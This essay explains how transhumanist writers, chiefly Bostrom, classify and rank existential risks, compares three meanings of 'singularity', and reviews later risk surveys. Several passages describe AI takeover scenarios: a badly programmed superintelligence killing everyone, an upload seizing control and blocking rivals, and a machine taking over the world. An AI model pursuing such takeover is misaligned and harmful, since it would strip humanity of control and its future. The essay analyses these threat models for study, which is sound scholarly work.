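# How transhumanist thinkers rank existential risks and treat the technological singularity

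## Transhumanism, existential risk and the meanings of "singularity"

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and the movement that holds this view. Its members did much to found the academic study of human extinction. The paper usually taken as the start of that field, *Existential Risks* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), appeared in the movement's own journal. It catalogues the ways in which intelligent life from Earth might die out or fall permanently short of what it could become. One is a badly programmed superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field and, with the wrong goals, might kill everyone. Yet the same paper recommends developing superintelligence early. Many transhumanists also looked forward to a technological singularity, a point at which greater-than-human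 intelligence changes the world so fast or so deeply that earlier expectations fail. Writers who catalogued extinction risks often hoped for this event too, although it could itself cause human extinction.

This may be a contradiction, but the apparent conflict comes partly from the vocabulary. "Singularity" has at least three meanings, and "existential risk" covers much more than extinction.

### The movement and its members

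The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, though not quite in the present sense, according to version 2.1 of *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003). Through the 1970s and 1980s, groups devoted to life extension, space colonies and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) worked mostly separately. The philosopher Max More then wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism, and magazines and mailing lists brought the groups together.

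The *FAQ* defines transhumanism in two senses. The first is a movement which holds that applied reason can and should fundamentally improve the human condition, above all through technologies that end ageing and enlarge human capacities. The second is the study of what such technologies would bring, including their dangers. Writing about extinction is therefore part of transhumanism by the movement's own definition.

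A posthuman is a being, descended from or made by humans, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Bostrom says it could be, for example, a gradually modified biological person, an upload (a mind transferred from a brain to a computer) or a wholly artificial intelligence. He adds that the word does not imply that ordinary humans have disappeared. The 2002 paper uses the word slightly more narrowly than the *FAQ*, for highly enhanced beings that "we might one day be able to become", a description that fits a wholly artificial intelligence less well.

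Four organisations recur in this history. More and his fellow writer Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and its board closed it in 2006, calling its mission essentially complete. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in 1998, which was renamed Humanity+ in 2008. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and still operates. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005, closed in 2024.

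Bostrom defines a transhumanist as someone who advocates transhumanism. That is correct but hard to apply to a novelist or an engineer who finds the ideas interesting. A more usable test is whether writers describe themselves as transhumanists, belong to one of the movement's organizations, or have written for its journals or founding documents. Any such test will be a bit arbitrary, since transhumanism is, in Bostrom's words, "a loosely defined movement" (*Transhumanist Values*, 2003).

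Holding office in a transhumanist organization is about the strongest evidence that someone is a transhumanist, and Bostrom, More and Pearce have all done so. Authorship is weaker evidence. The acknowledgements to the WTA's *Transhumanist FAQ* include Yudkowsky, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the artist Natasha Vita-More, but close to a hundred people contributed to the document, and some may have done little more than send in a correction. An article in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the WTA launched in 1999, is not conclusive either, since a peer-reviewed journal can publish critics. The evidence for Yudkowsky is better because Bostrom cites him as the representative of singularitarianism, a current within the movement whose adherents concentrate on creating smarter-than-human intelligence and giving it ethical sensibility.

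Several of the people most important to the idea of the singularity are borderline transhumanists. In his history of the movement, Bostrom lists Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the term, among the novelists who explored transhumanist themes. He describes Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, as a prominent voice whose standpoint had "strong transhumanist elements", and includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil for an influential book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The statistician I. J. Good published his argument about self-improving machines in 1965, well before the movement existed. All four supplied ideas that transhumanists took up, but this does not make them members of the movement. It seems safest to use them as evidence of where the ideas came from, and to rely on clear members for what transhumanists believed.

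### Existential and global catastrophic risks

Bostrom measures a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and he formally defines it as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The simplest example is a large enough asteroid impact.

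A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale from which humanity might still recover. Bostrom called this a "global endurable" risk in 2002, and one of his examples was a world war fought with conventional weapons. Other writers use "global catastrophic risk" more broadly to include extinction, but the narrower sense keeps it distinct from existential risk. A risk is existential if its harm would be permanent, so the death toll decides the classification only if nobody would survive. On Bostrom's account, humanity could recover even from a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan.

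*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar for "existential" needlessly high and so relegates historical violence on a planetary scale to a lesser class. Bostrom does say that an endurable risk need be neither acceptable nor minor, but he also calls the world wars and the great epidemics "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. The critics have a point that this perspective discounts the victims. Still, the distinction can survive the objection, because a disaster that permanently cuts off humanity's future differs from one that does not, even if that difference does not settle what to do about either.

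Bostrom's definition of an existential risk requires only some subjective probability of disaster, judged on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people responsible could not be sure then. This matters for the singularity because, by the same standard, a speculative machine can be listed as a risk before anyone has shown how to build it.

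The other feature of the definition is the word "potential". The definition covers both extinction and the loss of what humanity could have become. Bostrom includes the development of posthumans in that potential, and one of his four classes of disaster consists of futures in which humans survive but posthumans never develop. Staying as we are forever would therefore be an existential disaster. A reader who sees no particular value in posthumans has little reason to agree, and would list fewer risks. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later described existential risks more simply, as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity". This description is easier to accept at first, but applying it still requires deciding which futures would count as lost.

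Comparing these outcomes also requires deciding whose interests matter. The person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, while the impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist in the future.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever-accelerating progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The phrase is ambiguous, since it could refer to the acceleration or to what it leads to. Later writers gave the term more meanings, which Yudkowsky sorted into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

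An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which an intelligent system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. The idea is Good's, and Vinge (1993) quotes the key passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good imagines a machine that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design machines better than itself, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

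Good's argument shows that the process could start. Whether it would continue depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky makes this quantity explicit by comparing the process to a nuclear chain reaction. One initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.9, the total levels off at ten improvements and the process dies out, but if *k* is 1.1, the total grows without limit and the fiftieth round alone adds about 117 improvements. An explosion in the strong sense requires *k* to stay above one until the machines approach physical limits. Good's three steps do not establish that, because each gain might be harder to find than the one before.

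The answer may also depend on what is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs gains in chip production as well. Software has the shortest delays and chip factories the longest, so the three explosions would proceed at rather different speeds.

Vinge is associated with a different meaning of "singularity", a horizon beyond which prediction fails. He described it as a point past which people must throw away their models and "a new reality rules", and he reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Yudkowsky summarizes the reasoning behind the strong version using the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it does; likewise,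 to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as intelligent as it is. But this doesn't rule out predicting outcomes. A weak player cannot name Deep Blue's next move but can predict quite confidently who will win. People who study extinction care about the outcome, and they could know something about it without knowing the details.

Vinge describes the singularity as an event as well as a horizon beyond which prediction fails. He says that superhuman intelligence is its essence and that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He seems to have thought that a runaway in intelligence would produce the horizon. Bostrom points out that unpredictability is logically distinct from abruptness and needs its own argument. For example, a sudden change could go as expected, and a slow one could be impossible to foresee.

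The meaning of "singularity" most closely associated with Kurzweil is accelerating change. Technology helps produce more technology, so progress speeds up, but people intuitively expect the next few decades to resemble the last few. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil described the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he predicted it for around 2045. Such a specific date depends on the strong form of the claim, that progress follows smooth curves forecasters can extend.

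Yudkowsky argues that the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Extending today's trend in computing power to 2099, for example, means predicting what lies beyond Vinge's horizon. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion. An old Extropian *FAQ* even defined the singularity as the moment of fastest technological development, just before it starts to slow. Two people who say they expect the singularity can therefore disagree about nearly everything that follows.

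Whether the singularity belongs on a list of existential risks depends on what the word means. If it means accelerating change, it is a trend that brings both an engineered plague and the vaccine nearer, and listing it alongside nuclear war and the plague would partly count those risks twice. If it means a prediction horizon, it describes a limit on forecasting rather than a harm. If it means an intelligence explosion, it can go on the list, because it is a distinct event and one can try to estimate its probability and describe how it might kill people. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

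Bostrom's catalogue has no entry named "singularity", but it covers the danger under "badly programmed superintelligence". That risk is not quite the same as an intelligence explosion, since an explosion might produce a machine with good goals, and engineers might build a badly programmed superintelligence slowly, without an explosion.

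## How Bostrom's classification sorts the disasters

Bostrom first separates existential risks from other risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. He then divides the existential risks into four classes by how the future goes wrong. A singularity could end in several ways, and the bad endings fall under three of these classes.

### The grid of scope and intensity

Three levels of scope and two of intensity give six cells. In the journal version of the 2002 paper, Bostrom put an example in five of them and an X in the sixth, where existential risks belong:

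| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

"Terminal" is broader here than "fatal". A terminal harm either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose much of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. Examples are a life sentence in prison for one person and permanent enslavement for a people. An existential disaster is a terminal harm to humankind as a whole, so a disaster can be existential even if billions of people are alive afterward.

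The humanities scholars Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Calamity Theory*, object to the cell directly below the X, which classes genocide as a local disaster. They deny that genocide is a lesser disaster because it affects fewer people. People who commit genocide want to remove some ways of being human from the earth for good, and Schuster and Woods argue in *Endgame Philosophy* that this already fits Bostrom's phrase about permanently curtailing humanity's potential. "Local" is a strange word for a disaster in which a people can lose its whole future. Schuster and Woods also cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecosystem collapse, relocation and cultural disintegration that others now fear from climate change.

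Bostrom's caveat that an endurable risk need not be acceptable doesn't quite answer this point, because he classed genocide as terminal, not endurable. It differs from the category he marked X only in threatening fewer people. He also notes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, though endurable for humankind, could be terminal for persecuted ethnic groups.

Genocide does rank lower, though. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that, for any fixed probability, existential risks are more serious than risks of any other category. That ranking is hard to avoid if numbers matter at all, since a disaster that killed everyone would destroy every people at once. Schuster and Woods have a stronger case about what might follow from it. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Anyone who applied that figure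 literally would rarely find a reason to spend money on preventing a genocide. He calls the resulting priority a rule of thumb and grants that there are other moral ends, but he doesn't say how much weight they should get.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The names of the four classes come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

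In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or by design. Bostrom lists eleven, in what he takes to be their rough order of probability:

- deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
- nuclear holocaust
- the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity is living
- badly programmed superintelligence
- a genetically engineered biological agent
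- accidental misuse of nanotechnology
- something unforeseen
- physics disasters
- naturally occurring disease
- an asteroid or comet impact
- runaway global warming

Mature nanotechnology might let someone build bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter, and a malicious person could release them to eat the biosphere. A physics disaster might begin in a particle accelerator, if an experiment tipped empty space into a state of lower energy and started a bubble of destruction that expanded at the speed of light. Bostrom left out supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts because he thought them too unlikely to kill everyone.

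Even the definition of a bang rests on a value judgement, because, as Bostrom says, it tacitly assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing. If Schopenhauer were right that it is better not to exist, extinction would not be a disaster.

In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humankind permanently loses the potential to develop into posthumanity. This could happen if a catastrophe destroyed modern technology, because the survivors might never rebuild it if the easily mined coal, oil and ores were already gone. A world government or some other static social equilibrium could also cause a crunch by stopping technological progress and then securing itself with surveillance or mind control. Bostrom's model for this is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

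He also lists "dysgenic" pressures, under which intellectually talented people might have fewer children until the species became less clever. He gives two reasons not to worry: IQ scores had risen over the previous century, and natural evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. The last named crunch is technological arrest, in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult.

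In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. The scenarios Bostrom names are a takeover by an enhanced upload, a flawed superintelligence and a repressive global regime. He concedes that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. *Existential risk*, a reference article on the Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, calls the class "mainly undefined" for the same reason. On one view Bostrom mentions, even a long delay would count as a shriek.

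In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably evolves until the things people value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree. It might lose them through evolutionary competition, or a hostile alien civilisation might conquer it. The universe eventually running down does not qualify, because humanity could have realised a good part of its potential by then.

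Three of the four definitions depend on posthumanity. In a crunch it never comes, in a shriek it comes in a stunted form, and in a whimper it comes and then decays. Only bangs would look much the same on a list written by someone with no interest in transhumanism.

Technological arrest is an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition, even though it need not involve any deaths or wrongdoing. Bostrom notes that human activity could not properly be called its cause. He also argues that people should not blame technology for creating large existential risks, because without technology there would be no chance of avoiding an existential disaster.

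The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends entirely on the definition. If humans had remained hunter-gatherers and lived contentedly for another million years, they would, on Bostrom's account, certainly have failed, while a civilisation that develops dangerous machines at least has a chance of success. Someone who leaves posthumans out of human potential could rank the two the other way.

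### Where the outcomes of a singularity fall

If "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, its most familiar bad outcome is a badly programmed superintelligence, which Bostrom lists among the bangs. Such a machine could annihilate humankind, he writes, if its intellectual advantage gave it the power to do so. He suggests that its goals might go wrong if programmers mistakenly made a subgoal, something useful only as a means, into its overriding aim.

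The entry for flawed superintelligence among the shrieks describes almost the same event. A badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out its faulty goals. The difference must lie in what remains afterwards, since a shriek requires some form of posthumanity, and the machine itself may be enough. One of Bostrom's footnotes supports this reading. He considers a superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely, and says that the result would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity. (He calls the alternative a "whimper", but the footnote belongs to the list of crunches and the description fits a crunch, so this is probably a slip.)

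By the same reasoning, the definition of a bang, read strictly, would not cover a superintelligence that killed everyone and carried on, because it would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Bostrom nevertheless lists this case as a bang. Whether such successors would make up for the loss of humans is a separate dispute. The ambiguity doesn't affect whether the event is existential, but someone who added up only the bangs might leave out part of the danger from machines.

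An intelligence explosion could also begin with a human being. Bostrom imagines that researchers learn to upload minds before they can build human-level artificial intelligence. An upload would be easier to improve than a brain, because one could run it faster, give it more computing resources or streamline its design. Past some point it might start improving itself. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become superhuman while everyone else stayed roughly as they were. It might then prevent others from uploading and arrange the world to suit itself, which would be a shriek. In the worst case, the result would be "worse than worthless".

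Even if the first superintelligence worked exactly as intended, it could cause a disaster if the small group that controlled it chose bad goals. If the machine became powerful enough to take over the world, the posthuman future might reflect only the idiosyncratic values of its owners or designers. Bostrom puts this under repressive global regimes, another shriek.

The slowest bad outcome is the evolutionary whimper. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so they might evolve far faster than humans do. Some of them, whom Bostrom calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on unproductive things that people value, such as play. Others would spend everything on whatever was most productive.

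Suppose, for illustration, that the two groups start with equal wealth, and that in each round the productive group doubles its wealth while the hobbyists increase theirs by 90 per cent. After fifty rounds the hobbyists own about 7 per cent of the total. They are still far richer than when they started, and with nearly perfect property rights only their share would shrink. Without such rights they could die out altogether, and the activities that replaced theirs might not involve any consciousness.

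A society could tax the non-hobbyists to even things up, but societies that didn't would outcompete it. Bostrom concludes that the only way out may be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He offers this eleven-step argument as a suggestive narrative rather than a proof, which seems about right, since several of the steps are guesses about economies that nobody has seen.

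None of the four classes includes a transition that goes well. Bostrom describes one way to estimate the chance of creating a posthuman world, which is to add up the probabilities of the separate disasters and subtract the total from one. In a podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, Woods calls it an irony that superintelligence is "both the goal and the problem". This is a fair description of the scheme, but Bostrom is classifying outcomes rather than technologies, and a single cause can lead to several outcomes. Nuclear war also has more than one possible outcome, since it could kill everyone (a bang) or leave survivors who never rebuild (a crunch).

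### The revision of 2013

Bostrom later revised both scope and intensity. Scope now has five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Intensity, renamed severity, can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. An existential risk is at least pan-generational and at least crushing. The requirement that the harm last forever, once part of the meaning of "terminal", therefore now falls under scope. The examples on the new chart range from the loss of one hair to genocide, and they include ageing, which few people outside the movement would list as a risk.

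The four classes have plainer names and new definitions:

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest equivalent in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Shriek, and the evolutionary whimper |
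| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then permanently loses them | Whimper by alien conquest |

Technological maturity has replaced posthumanity in Bostrom's classification. It means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could, for example, enhance human biology, colonise space with self-replicating probes and build superintelligent minds. Bostrom says it need not do these things, as long as it could develop and deploy the technologies easily and quickly if it decided to. People who could become posthuman but preferred not to would therefore have reached maturity, whereas under the 2002 version they would not have reached posthumanity.

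This version keeps the transhumanist commitment in a weaker form. Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biological nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". He also defines "humanity" as intelligent life originating on Earth, so the word covers more than *Homo sapiens*.

The revision also counts as extinction a human population that dwindles to nothing over ten thousand years. This case was neither a bang, which had to be relatively sudden, nor a crunch, which required human life to continue. The revision splits whimpers into two kinds. In what Bostrom calls an "ephemeral realisation", a civilisation is doomed from the moment it matures, perhaps by evolutionary competition. Subsequent ruination covers civilisations that had done everything right but were ruined later, as might happen if aliens intervened. He says that people today need not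 worry about this second kind in practice, since all they can do about it is help humanity reach maturity in good shape.

Bostrom also now defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms, so only the other two classes require a view about what makes a future good. He says that an existential catastrophe is not by definition bad, all things considered.

Bloom and colleagues still use the old names (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) to explain the field. One of their examples of a crunch is technology hitting an insurmountable obstacle before anyone creates a superintelligence. Bostrom's own entry mentions only a failure to reach the posthuman world. The two descriptions are similar, but a reader of Bloom and colleagues' summary could easily conclude that never building a superintelligence is itself the disaster.

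### Sorting four cases

Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war ends human history. In Bostrom's 2002 classification, the smaller war would be a global endurable disaster if the survivors recovered and went on to flourish. The *risk* of all-out nuclear war is still existential beforehand, because nobody could be sure that they would recover. If they never did, the outcome would be a crunch, or in the later terms an "unrecovered collapse". If civilisation kept rebuilding and falling again without ever reaching maturity, the outcome would be a "recurrent collapse". Both kinds of collapse are forms of permanent stagnation.

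A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence is harder to place. Under the 2002 scheme, its classification depends on whether posthumans could still develop. A ban on artificial superintelligence alone might still allow long-lived people with enhanced bodies and somewhat better minds. It would then not be a crunch, but it could be a shriek if it allowed only a narrow enough kind of posthumanity. A ban on every intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans would exclude much of what Bostrom means by posthumanity, and would resemble his static social equilibrium. Under the 2013 scheme, a ban that kept humanity from ever becoming able to build superintelligence would be "plateauing", the remaining form of stagnation. A civilisation that could build superintelligence at short notice would not be stagnating merely because it kept deciding against it.

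Both versions require the ban to be permanent. A moratorium lifted after fifty or even five hundred years would not count as a crunch or as permanent stagnation. Ordinary laws are not guaranteed to last forever, which is presumably why Bostrom's examples of permanent regimes rely on surveillance and mind control.

A machine takeover that kills everyone is a bang in the 2002 list, but under Bostrom's later definitions it may not count as extinction. He takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. A superintelligence would meet that definition, so "humanity" in his sense would have survived. If the machine then reached technological maturity, the disaster would be a flawed realisation. One of his own examples is very close to this: machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence, leaving a wealthy future with nobody to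 enjoy it. If the machine broke down soon after killing everyone, the same takeover would count as extinction. The classification oddly depends on events after the last human has died, and most people would probably call both cases extinction.

The final case is a stable world of healthy, unenhanced humans who live in peace for as long as the Earth allows. Under Bostrom's 2002 classification, this is a crunch, whether enhancement proved too difficult or society prevented it. Under the 2013 classification, it is permanent stagnation if these people never reach technological maturity. If they do reach it and choose to stay as they are, the classification depends on whether their world realises only a small part of the value it could have had.

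Bostrom compares numbers of lives to argue that such a world might lose a great deal. If Earth held a billion people at a time for another billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ lives. He estimates that a civilisation that spread through space and ran minds on computers could support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. The healthy world would then contain one part in 10³⁶ of the possible total. The comparison establishes a great loss only if one assumes that extra lives add value, that this value adds up without limit, and that it makes no difference whether the people already exist.

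Bostrom also notes that the brightening sun may make the Earth uninhabitable in around a billion years, so a stagnant humanity might die out then. This argument doesn't depend on counting possible people in the same way, but it supports space travel more than becoming posthuman.

Schuster and Woods are astonished that anyone could see merely remaining human as an existential threat. In *Endgame Philosophy*, they compare this view with Bostrom's rule that people should maximise the chance of an "okay" outcome, meaning one that avoids existential disaster. By that definition, a world in which everyone is okay and stays that way would not count as "okay". They also doubt that technology is the right way to measure whether humanity has plateaued, since art and ethics enlarge human capacities too, and nobody knows what much wider aesthetic and environmental education would do.

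Their objection is persuasive against the 2002 definitions, which make posthumanity compulsory. It is weaker against the revision, which allows a mature civilisation to decline to change itself. In the revision, Bostrom gives a further reason for keeping posthumanity possible: people may be badly confused about what is valuable, and a later, wiser humanity should be able to choose differently. Someone with no wish to become posthuman could accept this reason.

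## How transhumanists rank the risks by probability

In 2002, Bostrom roughly ranked existential risks by probability, and researchers have since surveyed conference participants, forum readers and forecasters on similar questions. Molecular nanotechnology was first on Bostrom's list but has since fallen a long way, while AI has risen to or near the top. Climate change has usually ranked low, though people still dispute whether it should.

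### Bostrom's order of 2002

Bostrom offered his order of the bangs as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. His comments on each entry give some idea of his reasons:

| Rank | Disaster | Bostrom's comments on its likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | A destructive nanobot seems considerably easier to build than a defence against it, and requires no rare materials or large factories |
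| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | Stockpiles are still huge, the effects on the climate are uncertain, and new arms races could produce larger arsenals |
| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation | If advanced civilisations simulate their own past many times, almost all minds like ours may exist inside simulations |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers might give it the wrong goals by mistake |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | Researchers working on a contraceptive for mice accidentally made a mousepox virus with 100 per cent mortality, and the work soon appeared in the open literature |
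| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Careful engineering could prevent it, but military uses might bring serious risks of accident |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Future discoveries may reveal new ways to destroy the world |
| 8 | Physics disasters | Current theories seem to rule out the known scenarios, but experiments exist because nobody is sure what will happen |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | Travel, the food trade and city life help a new disease to spread |
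| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A body at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | People will, he hopes, have the technology to counteract it in time |

Asteroid impact is the only risk in the ranking for which Bostrom gives an observed frequency. One impact in 500,000 years is a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century, and the risk of extinction is lower still, because he thought that would probably take a larger body, 3 to 10 km across. Nobody could make the same calculation for nanobots or superintelligence, which rank high because of arguments about what people might do with technologies that did not exist.

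Fourth place also understates how much Bostrom worried about machines. He ranked the shrieks separately, with takeover by an enhanced upload first and flawed superintelligence second. He thought the shrieks had substantial probability and that a crunch was much less likely than a bang. A single combined list might have put superintelligence above nuclear war, but he gave no numbers for the separate entries, so this can't be checked.

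Natural hazards mostly rank near the bottom. Bostrom argues that because they have not destroyed humanity in hundreds of thousands of years, they are unlikely to do so in the next century or two. If nature had a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about two in a billion. New technologies have no such safety record, and Bostrom found that human activity was responsible for the top risks in all four classes.

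Bostrom himself points out a weakness in this argument. People can only look back from a planet where their ancestors survived, so they would see a long record of survival even if natural disasters usually sterilised planets like Earth. How much this matters depends on which other observers people should compare themselves with, which is an unsolved problem. He therefore bases the ranking on what he can say directly about each hazard, and leaves open whether indirect arguments support it.

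In his subjective opinion, it would be "misguided" to set the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure has no end date and covers all four classes, so it is not a forecast of extinction this century.

Bostrom also gives no calculation for the 25 per cent figure. Some of his evidence is indirect. The absence of visible aliens, for example, might mean that almost every civilisation destroys itself once it reaches a certain level of technology. But he accepts that aliens may be missing because an earlier step is improbable, perhaps the emergence of the first organisms that could copy themselves. Such evidence seems too weak to distinguish a 25 per cent risk from one of 10 or 50 per cent. His case for studying existential risks doesn't depend on the exact figure, though, since he thought even a 1 per cent risk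 would deserve very serious attention.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the guesses of participants at a conference in Oxford that July. Participants estimated the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. These were the medians:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
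|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | n/a | n/a | 19% |

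Nanotech weapons still ranked first, but AI was now tied with them. The rows overlap because "all wars" includes nuclear wars, so adding up the column would count some deaths twice.

The order depends heavily on the number of deaths. A natural pandemic ranked second as a cause of a million deaths but almost last as a cause of extinction. Dividing the extinction median by the median for a billion deaths gives a rough comparison: 0.01 for a natural pandemic (0.05/5), 0.1 for nuclear wars (1/10), 0.5 for nanotech weapons (5/10) and 1 for AI (5/5). AI is the only cause for which the two medians are equal. Participants seem to have thought that if a superintelligence killed a billion people, it would probably kill everyone. They also allowed for smaller AI disasters, since the median for a million deaths was twice as high.

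These ratios are not conditional probabilities, because the two medians may come from different people. For example, one participant might give 5 per cent for a billion deaths and 1 per cent for extinction, a second 20 and 5, and a third 5 and 5. Both medians are 5 per cent, so the ratio is 1, yet two of the three think that a disaster on that scale would probably leave survivors. Only the individual answers would show whether the real participants were like this.

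Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, and they left out non-responses. Some of these may have meant zero, in which case omitting them would push the medians up. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger more probability when it is divided into named parts, and the availability heuristic, the habit of judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. They do not report how many people answered or how many of them were transhumanists. Not everyone at the conference was a transhumanist, so the table shows the views of people interested in catastrophic risk rather than those of the movement.

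The survey also cannot show that opinion had shifted since 2002, because Bostrom's list was one man's judgement and the questionnaire left out some of his entries, including simulation shutdown and climate change.

### Later surveys and estimates

LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is close to transhumanism but not part of it. According to *2011 Survey Results*, a post on the forum, 4.3 per cent of the 1,090 respondents had signed up for cryonics and another 53.5 per cent were considering it. Respondents also chose the disaster they thought most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 17.8 per cent, followed by "unfriendly AI" with 16.5 and nuclear war with 13.9. Ecological collapse received 145 votes, or 13.3 per cent (the post gives 12.3, apparently a slip). Nanotechnology and asteroids tied for last at 4.2 per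 cent.

Nanotechnology's low ranking here doesn't necessarily contradict the 2008 result. If everyone considered it the second most likely disaster, it would receive no votes. The choice of categories also affects the ranking, because engineered and natural pandemics together received 26 per cent, well ahead of AI.

One reader of the forum reanalysed the answers of 822 respondents and found that those with stronger ties to the community were more likely to choose AI. The analysis measured ties by respondents' reputation on the site, how long they had belonged and how much of its core writing they had read. The respondents with stronger ties may have understood the problem better, or they may have picked up the view of Yudkowsky, who wrote much of that core material and had spent years warning about AI. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

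The best-known later estimates are in *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote with him in defence of cognitive enhancement, but he is better known as a founder of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He is perhaps close to transhumanism rather than part of it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Fodor (2020) notes in a critical review that about ten percentage points of this came from AI and three from engineered pandemics. *Toby Ord*, an online profile, lists his estimates for nuclear war and climate change as 1 in 1,000 each.

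Ord asked readers not to treat these numbers as precise or completely objective. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, according to a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. He put the risk from AI at about a hundred times the risk from climate change, which is a large gap even between rough estimates.

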